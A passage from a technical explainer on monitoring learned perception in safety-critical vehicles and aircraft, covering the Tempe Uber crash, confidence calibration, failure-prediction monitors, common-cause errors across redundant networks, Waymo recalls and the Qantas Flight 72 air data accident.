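Limit checks can catch a broken lead, which often sends the signal to zero or to the end of its scale. They miss slow drift for a while, and they tend to miss learned errors for a different reason. A network learns from correct answers, so even its wrong outputs usually resemble correct answers for some other picture, such as a runway of ordinary proportions or a person of ordinary height. Tightening the limits therefore catches few of these errors before it starts to reject good outputs.

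### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo testing an automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from recorded data that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

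| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
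| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Taken alone, each row up to 1.5 seconds would pass a check. All the labels were on the system's list, an unknown object may well be stationary, and a bicycle in a traffic lane usually follows the lane. The system also kept track of where she was until the crash, but it wrongly predicted where she would go next.

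The system predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, the list of its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history, so it could not work out a direction and predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label lasted, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. Neither prediction crossed in front of the car, although a line through the woman's successive positions would have. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

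The delay left too little distance to stop. The designers had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and had also limited how quickly it could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, and stopping within those limits would have taken about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. The software then held back any braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this pause because of concerns about false alarms. It works like the confirmation time of a vane monitor, and it took up most of the remaining time. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, looked down until about a second before impact.

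According to the NTSB, the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. A check that counted label changes could have raised an alarm by 2.7 seconds before impact. The wrong labels were only part of the problem, because the system was also designed to drop an object's tracking history when its label changed. Uber could fix this without improving the classifier, and after the crash it changed the software to keep the object's earlier positions.

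The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians with a separate radar and camera. Uber had switched it off during automated driving to avoid interference between the radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The result is probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but it suggests that a separate system with different software could have detected an error that the main system's status reports did not show.

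### Confidence scores and calibration

A sensor's status flag and a network's confidence score both accompany an output and affect how far the rest of the system relies on it. Unlike the flag, which comes from tests of the hardware, the score comes from the same calculation as the output, so whatever in the picture leads the network to the wrong answer can also raise the score.

Suppose a network has three classes, vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian, and produces raw scores of 5, 1 and 0 for an object. The usual last step, called softmax, raises e to the power of each raw score and divides by the total. The score for "vehicle" is

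e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 148.4 / 152.1 ≈ 0.98.

The three results always add up to 1, even if the object is a deer. If the raw scores are first divided by 2, "vehicle" still has the highest score, but it is 0.82. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax only rescales numbers and was not designed to give meaningful probabilities. The probabilities it gives are often overconfident.

A network is calibrated when the uncertainty it outputs matches how often, or how far, it is wrong. If a calibrated detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9, about 900 of them are correct. If only 700 are correct, the detector is overconfident, and an engineer can divide the raw scores by increasingly large numbers until the resulting scores match the accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. A network that locates a runway corner may output a standard deviation instead. If the standard deviation is 2 pixels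 and the errors follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of the errors should be smaller than 2 pixels along each axis.

A detector can be calibrated on average but badly wrong in one condition. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9 come from daytime pictures, and 893 of these are correct. The other 50 come from pictures taken at dusk, and 7 of these are correct. In total, 900 detections are correct, which matches the score, but the accuracy at dusk is only 14 per cent. If the labelled set contained no dusk pictures, the engineer would have no way of knowing this.

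Unfamiliar pictures can also produce very high scores. Training raises the raw score of the right class on the training pictures, but it does not limit raw scores on other pictures. An unfamiliar object may strongly show a feature that the network uses to recognize vehicles. The raw score for vehicles is then much higher than the others, and the softmax score for vehicles is close to 1.

Some methods replace the single score with a spread of answers. One popular method runs the network several times with different parts switched off at random, and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. According to Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, and approximate methods are either also too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

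A missed object usually has no score to examine, because a detector reports scores only for the boxes it outputs and normally discards candidate boxes that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a candidate box around a person scores 0.3, the output includes neither the box nor its score.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Because the network's own score is unreliable on unfamiliar pictures, engineers add separate monitors. The simplest kind checks operating conditions, such as the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's position on the approach. Another kind, called out-of-distribution detection, compares the incoming picture with the training pictures and rejects it if it is too different. A more recent kind is designed to predict directly whether the network will be wrong on a given picture. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*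 separates the last two because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) shows how much the difference matters. The experiment ran a YOLOv8 detector on 2,693 test photographs containing 10,777 people. Without a monitor, the detector missed 35.7 per cent of the people. These errors occurred on ordinary photographs, without any injected faults.

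They compared several monitors that measure unfamiliarity. One of them stores the detector's internal features for the training pictures and rejects a new picture if its features are far from their fifth-closest match. Their own monitor instead learns from examples of the detector's successes and failures, where a picture counts as unsafe if the detector missed anybody in it. It also uses a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features without human labels. Trained encoders convert each network's internal features into a list of 64 numbers. The monitor treats each list as a direction in space and marks the picture as unsafe if the angle between the two directions is large.

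The team set each monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on familiar pictures, then kept that threshold for six sets of unfamiliar pictures: cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. The table gives the share of people the detector missed in the pictures each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Familiar pictures | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar sets |
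|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to similar training pictures (KNN) | 34.9% | 31.7% | 67.2% |
| Departure from the main patterns in training features (ViM) | 34.5% | 32.7% | 67.6% |
| Unusual correlations between features (GRAM) | 34.6% | 32.2% | 70.2% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' failure predictor | 15.5% | 28.6% | 65.8% |

On familiar pictures, the unfamiliarity monitors reduced the share of missed people by only about one percentage point. That makes sense, because most of the misses were on pictures much like those in training. The failure predictor more than halved the share by rejecting pictures, but it did not find any of the missed people. The test pictures contain four people on average, and one miss makes a picture unsafe, so the predictor probably rejects crowded scenes first. A car or an aircraft needs a safe fallback whenever its monitor rejects a picture.

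The results on unfamiliar pictures are much weaker. The failure predictor had the best average but did worse than simpler monitors on sketches and handmade objects. The detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the pictures that the predictor accepted. The bad-weather set is more relevant to aircraft, which are unlikely to need to recognise people in tattoos, and there the detector still missed more than a quarter. The false-alarm rate is also high by aviation standards. At ten pictures a second, a 5 per cent rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, whereas Ossmann and Joos's air-data monitors raised none in simulation.

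*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related test for runway networks. Engineers first identify the internal features on which the position estimate depends. In operation, a monitor discards the estimate if those features are absent. The test is meant to catch images that look valid and produce a confident estimate without activating those features. It might well fail to catch a corner placed on the wrong marking, though, since a clearly painted marking could activate the right kind of feature in the wrong place.

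Ferreira and colleagues' survey describes conflicting experiments and mentions an earlier comparison in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. It also finds that monitors that look for statistical patterns in the image are good at detecting defective sensors and changes in light or weather, but fall short on subtler changes such as a new class of object.

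### Experiments on perception monitors

Other monitors check the list of objects instead of the image. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) presents one for roadside sensors that send object lists to automated cars. It extends the range check by testing, for example, whether an object lies within the sensor's field of view or behind something that should hide it.

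The method divides belief among "the object exists", "it does not exist" and "unknown". A is the product of the factors for the sensor's general reliability, its field of view and occlusion, and B is the product of the factors for the object's own attributes. Belief in existence is A × B, belief in non-existence is A × (1 − B), and the remaining 1 − A is unknown. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.5, the three values are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If the object lies far enough outside the expected field of view to reduce A to 0.4, they become 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Odd attributes therefore increase the belief that the object is a phantom, while an odd position mainly increases the unknown share.

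Geissler and colleagues tested the method in simulation with three faults from a list of problems found in real roadside trials. The list includes misaligned sensors, dirty surfaces, failing components and badly chosen thresholds. Each injected fault left a characteristic pattern in the plausibility scores. The faults were realistic but artificial, and the experiment did not measure how the checks perform on errors that a neural network makes by itself.

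*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) also used artificial faults, in a simulated spacecraft that finds its position from known points on an asteroid. The three test cases were a disturbance that rotated the camera, a broken lens that filled part of the picture with random pixels, and a flight past a region where extreme lighting hid many of the points. Six measurements, such as image sharpness and the number of points found, served as symptoms. The monitor calculated which symptoms each fault would produce in the current view, compared them with the observed ones and updated the probability of each fault.

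All the methods Han and colleagues tried, including simple fixed thresholds, identified the severe faults within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only an active version succeeded, which turned the spacecraft to get a more informative view. The take-off check on the 737 MAX's vanes uses the same principle. An aircraft about to land has much less freedom to manoeuvre for a test. Han and colleagues also assumed that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is one of the listed faults. Their simulated camera system used geometry rather than a neural network, so the experiment contained no learned errors, although they intend the method for learned perception too.

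In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested a monitor on errors that neural networks had made by themselves. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. Apollo used one neural network for the camera and another for the lidar, took detections directly from the radar, and fused the three. They staged difficult scenes in different light and weather, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. The simulator supplied the objects' true positions, so they knew when Apollo was wrong.

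Every 0.3 seconds the monitor compared each pair of object lists from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion. It checked whether the lists had the same number of objects in the area that both covered, whether matching objects were less than 2.5 metres apart, and whether their labels agreed. These three checks on six pairs made 18 tests. The count is a crude measure because the totals still match if the camera misses one car and reports a phantom object elsewhere, although the position test may then catch the mismatch.

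A simple rule that raised an alarm if any test failed was right about whether something was wrong 89 per cent of the time. Most of the methods caught more than 80 per cent of the failures (their recall), and more than 90 per cent of their alarms were correct (their precision). Working out which component or output had failed was harder. The best all-round method, a probabilistic one, had an overall accuracy of about 93 per cent, but this figure includes the many cases where a component was working properly. In one set of results, its precision was 85 per cent and its recall 67 per cent, so it left about a third of the failures unidentified. These are old systems in a simulator, and current detectors may fail less often or in different places.

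Antonante and colleagues also calculated how many simultaneous failures the tests could always identify. The number is five if every comparison that involves a failure raises an alarm, and three if two wrong outputs can agree and pass. If a pass counts as no evidence, the tests are not guaranteed to identify even one failure.

In another scene, which was not in the training data, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but both the lidar and the camera missed it. Because their object lists agreed, the alarm stopped for a few metres, until the radar detected the deer again. The researchers suggest a better test that would account for the fact that an object outside a sensor's field of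 view has probably not disappeared.

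## Why do units running the same network fail together, and for many frames at a time?

The alarm in the deer experiment stopped because the camera and the lidar made the same mistake. The scene was not in the training data, so this may have been a common-cause error, in which one cause makes several units wrong together. A common-cause error is coherent if the wrong values also agree. A voter works well against errors that affect one unit at a time, but when the error is coherent, it outputs the wrong value.

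### Three units and a vote

Suppose that each of three vanes is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The middle value can be wrong only if at least two vanes are wrong. There are three pairs of vanes, and both vanes in a pair are wrong with probability p², so the middle value is wrong with probability about 3p² (exactly, 3p² − 2p³). If p is one in 1,000, that is about three in a million, less than 1/300 of the error rate of a single vane.

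Three copies of one network that receive the same picture are either all right or all wrong, so a vote among them fails with probability p, just as a single copy does. The extra computers still protect against dead processors and flipped bits, which affect one copy at a time. A disagreement between the copies therefore suggests a hardware fault, but agreement is no evidence that the network's output is correct.

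Giving each unit its own camera makes the units slightly less likely to fail together. If two cameras are half a metre apart and point the same way, their lines of sight to a runway 2 kilometres ahead differ by about 0.014 degrees. If each camera spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, one pixel covers about 0.031 degrees, so the runway shifts by less than half a pixel between the two pictures. Even that shift can matter, since Theau and Ducoffe found that a network's error can change abruptly when the picture changes only a little. An error that depends on such fine detail may well occur in only one camera's picture, and the vote can then remove it. Fog, dusk and unfamiliar markings appear in every picture, so they can still cause all the units to fail together.

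Suppose a network is wrong on one picture in 1,000, and four fifths of its errors come from conditions that all three cameras share. The shared errors alone make the vote fail with probability 0.0008. The other errors, at 0.0002 per camera, occur independently and add only 3 × 0.0002², or about one in eight million. Using three cameras instead of one therefore removes about a fifth of the failures, and using a hundred would remove hardly any more. Engineers who analyse redundant hardware use the same split and call the shared fraction the beta factor.

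Placing the cameras farther apart can reduce the fraction of errors they share. TaxiNet's camera was on the right wing, where the aircraft's shadow entered its image in the afternoon. The shadow would probably have entered a left-wing camera's image at other hours. But both cameras would have faced the same dim light in the early morning and the same missing markings where the runways crossed.

### Separately developed versions

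A designer could instead use three different networks, developed by teams that don't communicate with each other. Software engineers had the same idea for ordinary programs long before neural networks were used in flight. Several teams write a program to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), shows that programs developed independently do not, in general, fail independently.

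Their argument rests on a function θ(x), the share of all the versions such teams might develop that fail on input x. For a perception network, x is a picture, and θ(x) is high if most networks would get that picture wrong. Now pick two versions at random. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

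where E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version. The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Otherwise two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even though nobody copied anybody.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. The difference comes from the shared conditions, since neither coin influences the other.

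The effect is much larger if a few inputs are very hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that θ is 0.5 in 1 per cent of scenes and 0.001 in the rest.

| | Hard scenes (1%) | Other scenes (99%) | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0060 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 |
| At least two of three fail | 0.5 | 0.000003 | 0.0050 |
| At least two of three fail, assuming independence | – | – | 0.00011 |

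The vote lowers the failure rate only from 0.0060 to 0.0050. An engineer who measured 0.0060 for each version and assumed independence would expect 0.00011, about 47 times lower than the actual rate. The vote removes almost all failures in the easy scenes, but those scenes caused only a sixth of each version's failures.

More versions would not help here, because if each version has an even chance of failing, so does the majority of any odd number of them. The failure rate therefore cannot fall below 0.0050. If θ is above 0.5, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. At 0.6, a vote of three fails with probability 0.648 and a vote of five with probability 0.683.

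Eckhardt and Lee also give a milder example, in which a version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average and no input causes more than a tenth of the versions to fail. Five versions then reduce the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would reduce it more than 100,000-fold if they failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent these distributions too, because nobody had measured θ.

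The formula gives an average over pairs, so a particular pair may fail together less often, and two versions might even fail on entirely different inputs. Designers can aim for this by choosing networks whose hard scenes differ, such as one for a camera and one for a radar. With difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, both fail with probability E[θ₁]·E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂), and the covariance can be negative. If each network has the failure rates in the table but their hard scenes never coincide, both fail with probability 0.000011. That is less than a third of what independence predicts, and over 200 times less than for two networks with the same hard scenes. The overlap between hard scenes therefore matters more than how many teams built the networks.

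Improving the versions can make their failures overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the model to versions that developers debug over time, and examines the trade-off between reliability and diversity. Something similar probably happens if several teams retrain their networks on the same collection of difficult pictures. Each network improves, but the remaining errors are more likely to be common to all of them.

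Eckhardt and Lee count the system as failed whenever most of its versions are wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. But whether they differ matters to a monitor, because if two networks place the runway in different wrong places, their disagreement can at least raise an alarm.

### How often do the wrong answers agree?

Shared errors have been measured often in language models, which are neural networks that produce text, because many developers train them and anyone can give them all the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one question set and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement even when both models in a pair were wrong. More accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on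 average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which makes the ten worth only about 3.5 independent judges. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models from different developers, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

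These percentages do not apply to cameras. Language models learn from much of the same text, and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so some agreement is due to chance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone study provides more direct, though small-scale, evidence. Its three detectors had different designs, but all of them missed everyone in the darkest simulated pictures. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ was close to 1 for those pictures. The errors were also coherent, because a missed person always produces the same empty result.

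### Two collisions with one pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo car was driving. The car's front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

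Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 444 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. A recall for a badly made bolt may involve only a few batches, but every car running this software had the same flaw. The second car still collided even though it approached at a different time and presumably from a slightly different position.

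The report attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, and does not describe a missed detection. The prediction was wrong because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. The report also does not specify whether a neural network made the prediction. The case is therefore good evidence that identical software fails together, but weaker evidence about learned perception.

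Three Waymo recalls between December 2025 and June 2026 each covered thousands of vehicles, and they also involved more than perception.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out | Predicting what others intended, then deciding to move |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | Responding to a hazard already detected |
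| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognising the closure, ranking the hazards, or both |

The school-bus problem began with a software update in August 2025, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but it caused no trouble of this kind until the update changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Cars that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The company links 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, and no collisions. It updated the whole fleet in under two weeks that November, faster than anyone could repair 3,000 bent vanes, but the error had also reached the whole fleet through an update.

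Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that may slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. A perfect detector would not have helped, because the cars had already detected the flooding. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives the number of vehicles.

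The freeway recall comes closest to a learned error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the events to the cars ranking other hazards above the closure "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so perception may account for only some of them. Twelve of the 13 events fell on two days, as one would expect if a closure, rather than a worn part, triggers the error in each car that reaches it.

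Waymo changed the software in June, but the problem came back. Three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents followed corrective action after the ones in May. A further recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without injuries or collisions. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The Straits Times' *Waymo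 recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a permanent one.

An airline whose aircraft all use the same neural network to locate the runway would face the same kind of risk. If haze at one airport causes the network to make an error, each aircraft arriving that evening may get the same wrong position. A pilot who diverts cannot assume that the next aircraft will do better. Because the errors share a cause, twenty bad approaches in one evening are closer to one test of the network than to twenty independent tests.

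### The same error, frame after frame

A camera takes perhaps 30 pictures, or frames, a second. An aircraft approaching a runway 2 kilometres away gets only about 0.1 per cent closer between frames, so the network receives nearly the same picture and tends to make nearly the same error. How long the error lasts depends on how long its cause stays in the picture. TaxiNet's error at the crossing lasted for a stretch of runway, but the aircraft's shadow could stay in the picture all afternoon.

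An error rate per frame therefore doesn't show how long errors last. Suppose a network is wrong in one frame out of 1,000, and each approach lasts three minutes, or 5,400 frames. If the errors are independent, 99.5 per cent of approaches contain at least one, but each lasts a thirtieth of a second and the next frame corrects it. If the errors are instead concentrated in whole approaches, one approach in 1,000 is wrong from beginning to end and the rest have no errors. The rate per frame is the same in both cases, but only the errors in the second case last long enough to steer an aircraft to the wrong place.

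The same is true of missed objects. If a detector misses an aircraft in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. If each miss is instead followed by another with probability 0.95, and the overall rate is still 10 per cent, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 6 per cent.

For a measured position, engineers describe the resemblance between frames with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If each frame's error has variance σ² and every pair of frames has correlation ρ, the sum of n errors has variance nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

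σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

With ten frames and ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/10, so the standard deviation falls by 68 per cent. With ρ = 0.8, the variance is 0.82σ², and the standard deviation falls by only 9 per cent. The ten frames are then equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. However many frames are averaged at this correlation, the standard deviation can't fall by more than 11 per cent, because the variance never falls below ρσ². By the same formula, with ρ = 0.21, Hossain and colleagues' ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

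Frames further apart are usually less alike. If the correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring frames, 0.64 between frames two apart, and so on, averaging ten frames reduces the standard deviation by 26 per cent, and averaging enough frames removes the error. A constant ρ better models a cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as haze or repainted markings. A faster camera helps little in either case, since the extra frames are even more like their neighbours.

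### What repeated errors do to a filter

Navigation systems generally use a Kalman filter rather than a plain average. The filter combines each new measurement with the current estimate, weighting the two according to their variances, and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. The standard filter assumes that measurement errors are independent from one moment to the next, so its computed uncertainty shrinks with every frame.

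Suppose the network's position errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres and a constant ρ of 0.8. Each error then has two parts: an offset that stays the same throughout the approach, with a standard deviation of 8.9 metres, and a fresh error in every frame, with a standard deviation of 4.5 metres. Assume that inertial sensors track the aircraft's motion perfectly, so the filter only has to estimate the aircraft's starting position. After ten seconds and 300 frames, the filter calculates an uncertainty of 10/√300, or 0.6 metres. The fresh errors have almost averaged out but the offset has not, so the real uncertainty is still 8.9 metres, about 15 times the calculated figure.

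Underestimating the camera's error also causes the filter to weight other sensors wrongly. Suppose a satellite receiver gives a position with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The filter gives 96 per cent of the weight to the camera and 4 per cent to the receiver, when the right weights are about 10 per cent for the camera and 90 per cent for the receiver. The error in the combined position has a standard deviation of 8.6 metres, which is worse than using the receiver alone. Correct weighting would have reduced it to 2.8 metres.

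Many filters also reject any measurement that differs from the estimate by more than about three standard deviations, which is 9.2 metres in this example. If the camera's offset is 12 metres or more, as it would be on about 18 per cent of approaches, the filter discards most of the receiver's good readings as faulty. Two frozen vanes can outvote the only working one in much the same way, but here a single network overrides the receiver by repeating the same error 300 times.

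Real filters add some uncertainty at each step to allow for imperfect knowledge of the aircraft's motion, so the uncertainty they report eventually stops shrinking. That allowance is meant for a different source of error and would match the network's error only by luck. A designer can instead give the filter a larger variance for each frame. In the example above, the standard deviation would have to be about 155 metres per frame, instead of 10, for the filter to report the right uncertainty after 300 frames. That value would be wrong for any other number of frames, and the filter would respond very slowly when the camera correctly detected a real change.

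A better method is to have the filter estimate the network's offset as an additional unknown. This requires another source of position, because a camera alone cannot distinguish an aircraft 9 metres left of the centreline from one on the centreline whose measurements are off by 9 metres. The offset may also change suddenly when the shadow or crossing that caused it leaves the picture. To tune the filter, engineers need recordings of whole approaches in many conditions, because a test set of unrelated pictures gives the size of the errors but not how long they last.

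## Have real aircraft sensors failed in these ways too?

A learned error can look like a good reading, depend on conditions, and affect several units at once. Physical sensors on aircraft have produced errors with each of these properties. The best-documented cases involve angle-of-attack vanes on Airbus aircraft. Investigators in Australia, France and Germany have described how the usual checks failed to contain the errors.

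### Healthy vanes that agree on a wrong angle

A vane measures the angle of the air flowing past its own spot on the fuselage. The fuselage bends that air, so even a working vane measures a different angle from the one at which the whole aircraft meets the airflow. The difference depends on the flight condition. Engineers calibrate for it in advance, and the air data unit, the computer that reads the vane, corrects each reading. Without that correction, the vane would have an error e(x) rather like a network's, where x is the flight condition instead of a picture.

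Some error can remain in the vane readings during a sideslip, when the aircraft flies slightly sideways through the air. The Airbus A330 has vane 1 on the left of the fuselage and vanes 2 and 3 close together on the right. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the two right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and a vote then rejects vane 1 even if it is the most accurate. To use invented numbers, suppose the true angle is 3 degrees, and a sideslip makes the right-hand vanes read 4 and the left-hand one 2. The middle value is 4, but the average of vanes 1 and 2 is 3, so the A330's flight computers used that average instead of the middle value.

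Something similar happened in December 1991 on a test flight of an A340, a four-engined aircraft closely related to the A330. Vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected vane 1, which was right. They were using the logic of the smaller A320, which was already in service, and reviews and simulations before the flight had not shown a need to change it. Airbus then redesigned the logic, but the new version contained the flaw behind an accident almost 17 years later.

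### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Within three minutes, the nose pitched down again, less sharply. The accident injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

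The other two units worked normally throughout, so a plain middle-value vote would have ignored the bad readings. The computers used the average of vanes 1 and 2, which needed extra protection, so they limited how fast it could change. If either vane differed too much from the middle value of the three, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight.

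Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time that the aircraft could rely on a stored angle while manoeuvring. The computers therefore had to take a fresh reading at the end of that period. They used one sample of the average without applying the rate limit or comparing the vanes with the middle value again. Airbus later reproduced the first pitch-down in simulation with this sequence:

| Time from first spike | Vane 1 | Angle the computers used |
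|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Jumps to 50.6° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Before 1 second | Returns to normal, so the computers do not reject the unit | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | At 50.6° again, in a second spike | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | Stays at 50.6° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | Returns to normal | Falls gradually from 26° |

At 26 degrees the wing would stall, so two protective functions together moved the elevators by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the pitch. The rate limit was meant to slow a false rise, but it now slowed the return to the correct value. One of the two functions also had a range limit and would have switched off if the angle had gone above 30 degrees, but averaging the false reading of 50.6 degrees with a good one brought the value back inside the limit.

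The spare computers also did not prevent a second pitch-down. Each primary computer had two channels, and different teams wrote the software for each channel from the same specification. Both channels followed the same flawed rule and disagreed only because they read the vanes at slightly different moments. That disagreement made the first computer give up control of the elevators. The second computer took over with the same algorithm and was controlling the elevators when the nose dropped again.

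No part of the flight computers had broken. To borrow terms from ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, the algorithm had a functional insufficiency and the faulty air data unit supplied the triggering condition. Every A330 and A340 with that software had the same insufficiency.

### What the failure analysis left out

The faulty unit probably produced many of the spikes by attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. A correct measurement of something else could then reach the flight computers labeled as an angle of attack. The unit flagged its inertial data, such as pitch attitude, as invalid, but it continued to mark the air data as valid because none of its built-in tests checked for this kind of error.

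In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract and classed it as hazardous, one level below catastrophic. Airbus identified only one possible cause, which was two air data units being wrong at the same time. Using failure analyses from the units' suppliers, it calculated the probability as less than one in a billion per flight hour. The supplier's analysis for this model of unit did not include repeated, undetected spikes. Airbus knew that spikes could occur on many flights, but it had seen very few on any single flight and had concluded that the algorithm could cope with any failure of one unit.

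A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and the ATSB knows of no other case in which this flaw made one pitch down. One event in 28 million hours is within the range permitted for a hazardous condition, between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour. It is about 36 times the rate in Airbus's own stricter target, although a single event is not enough to establish a rate.

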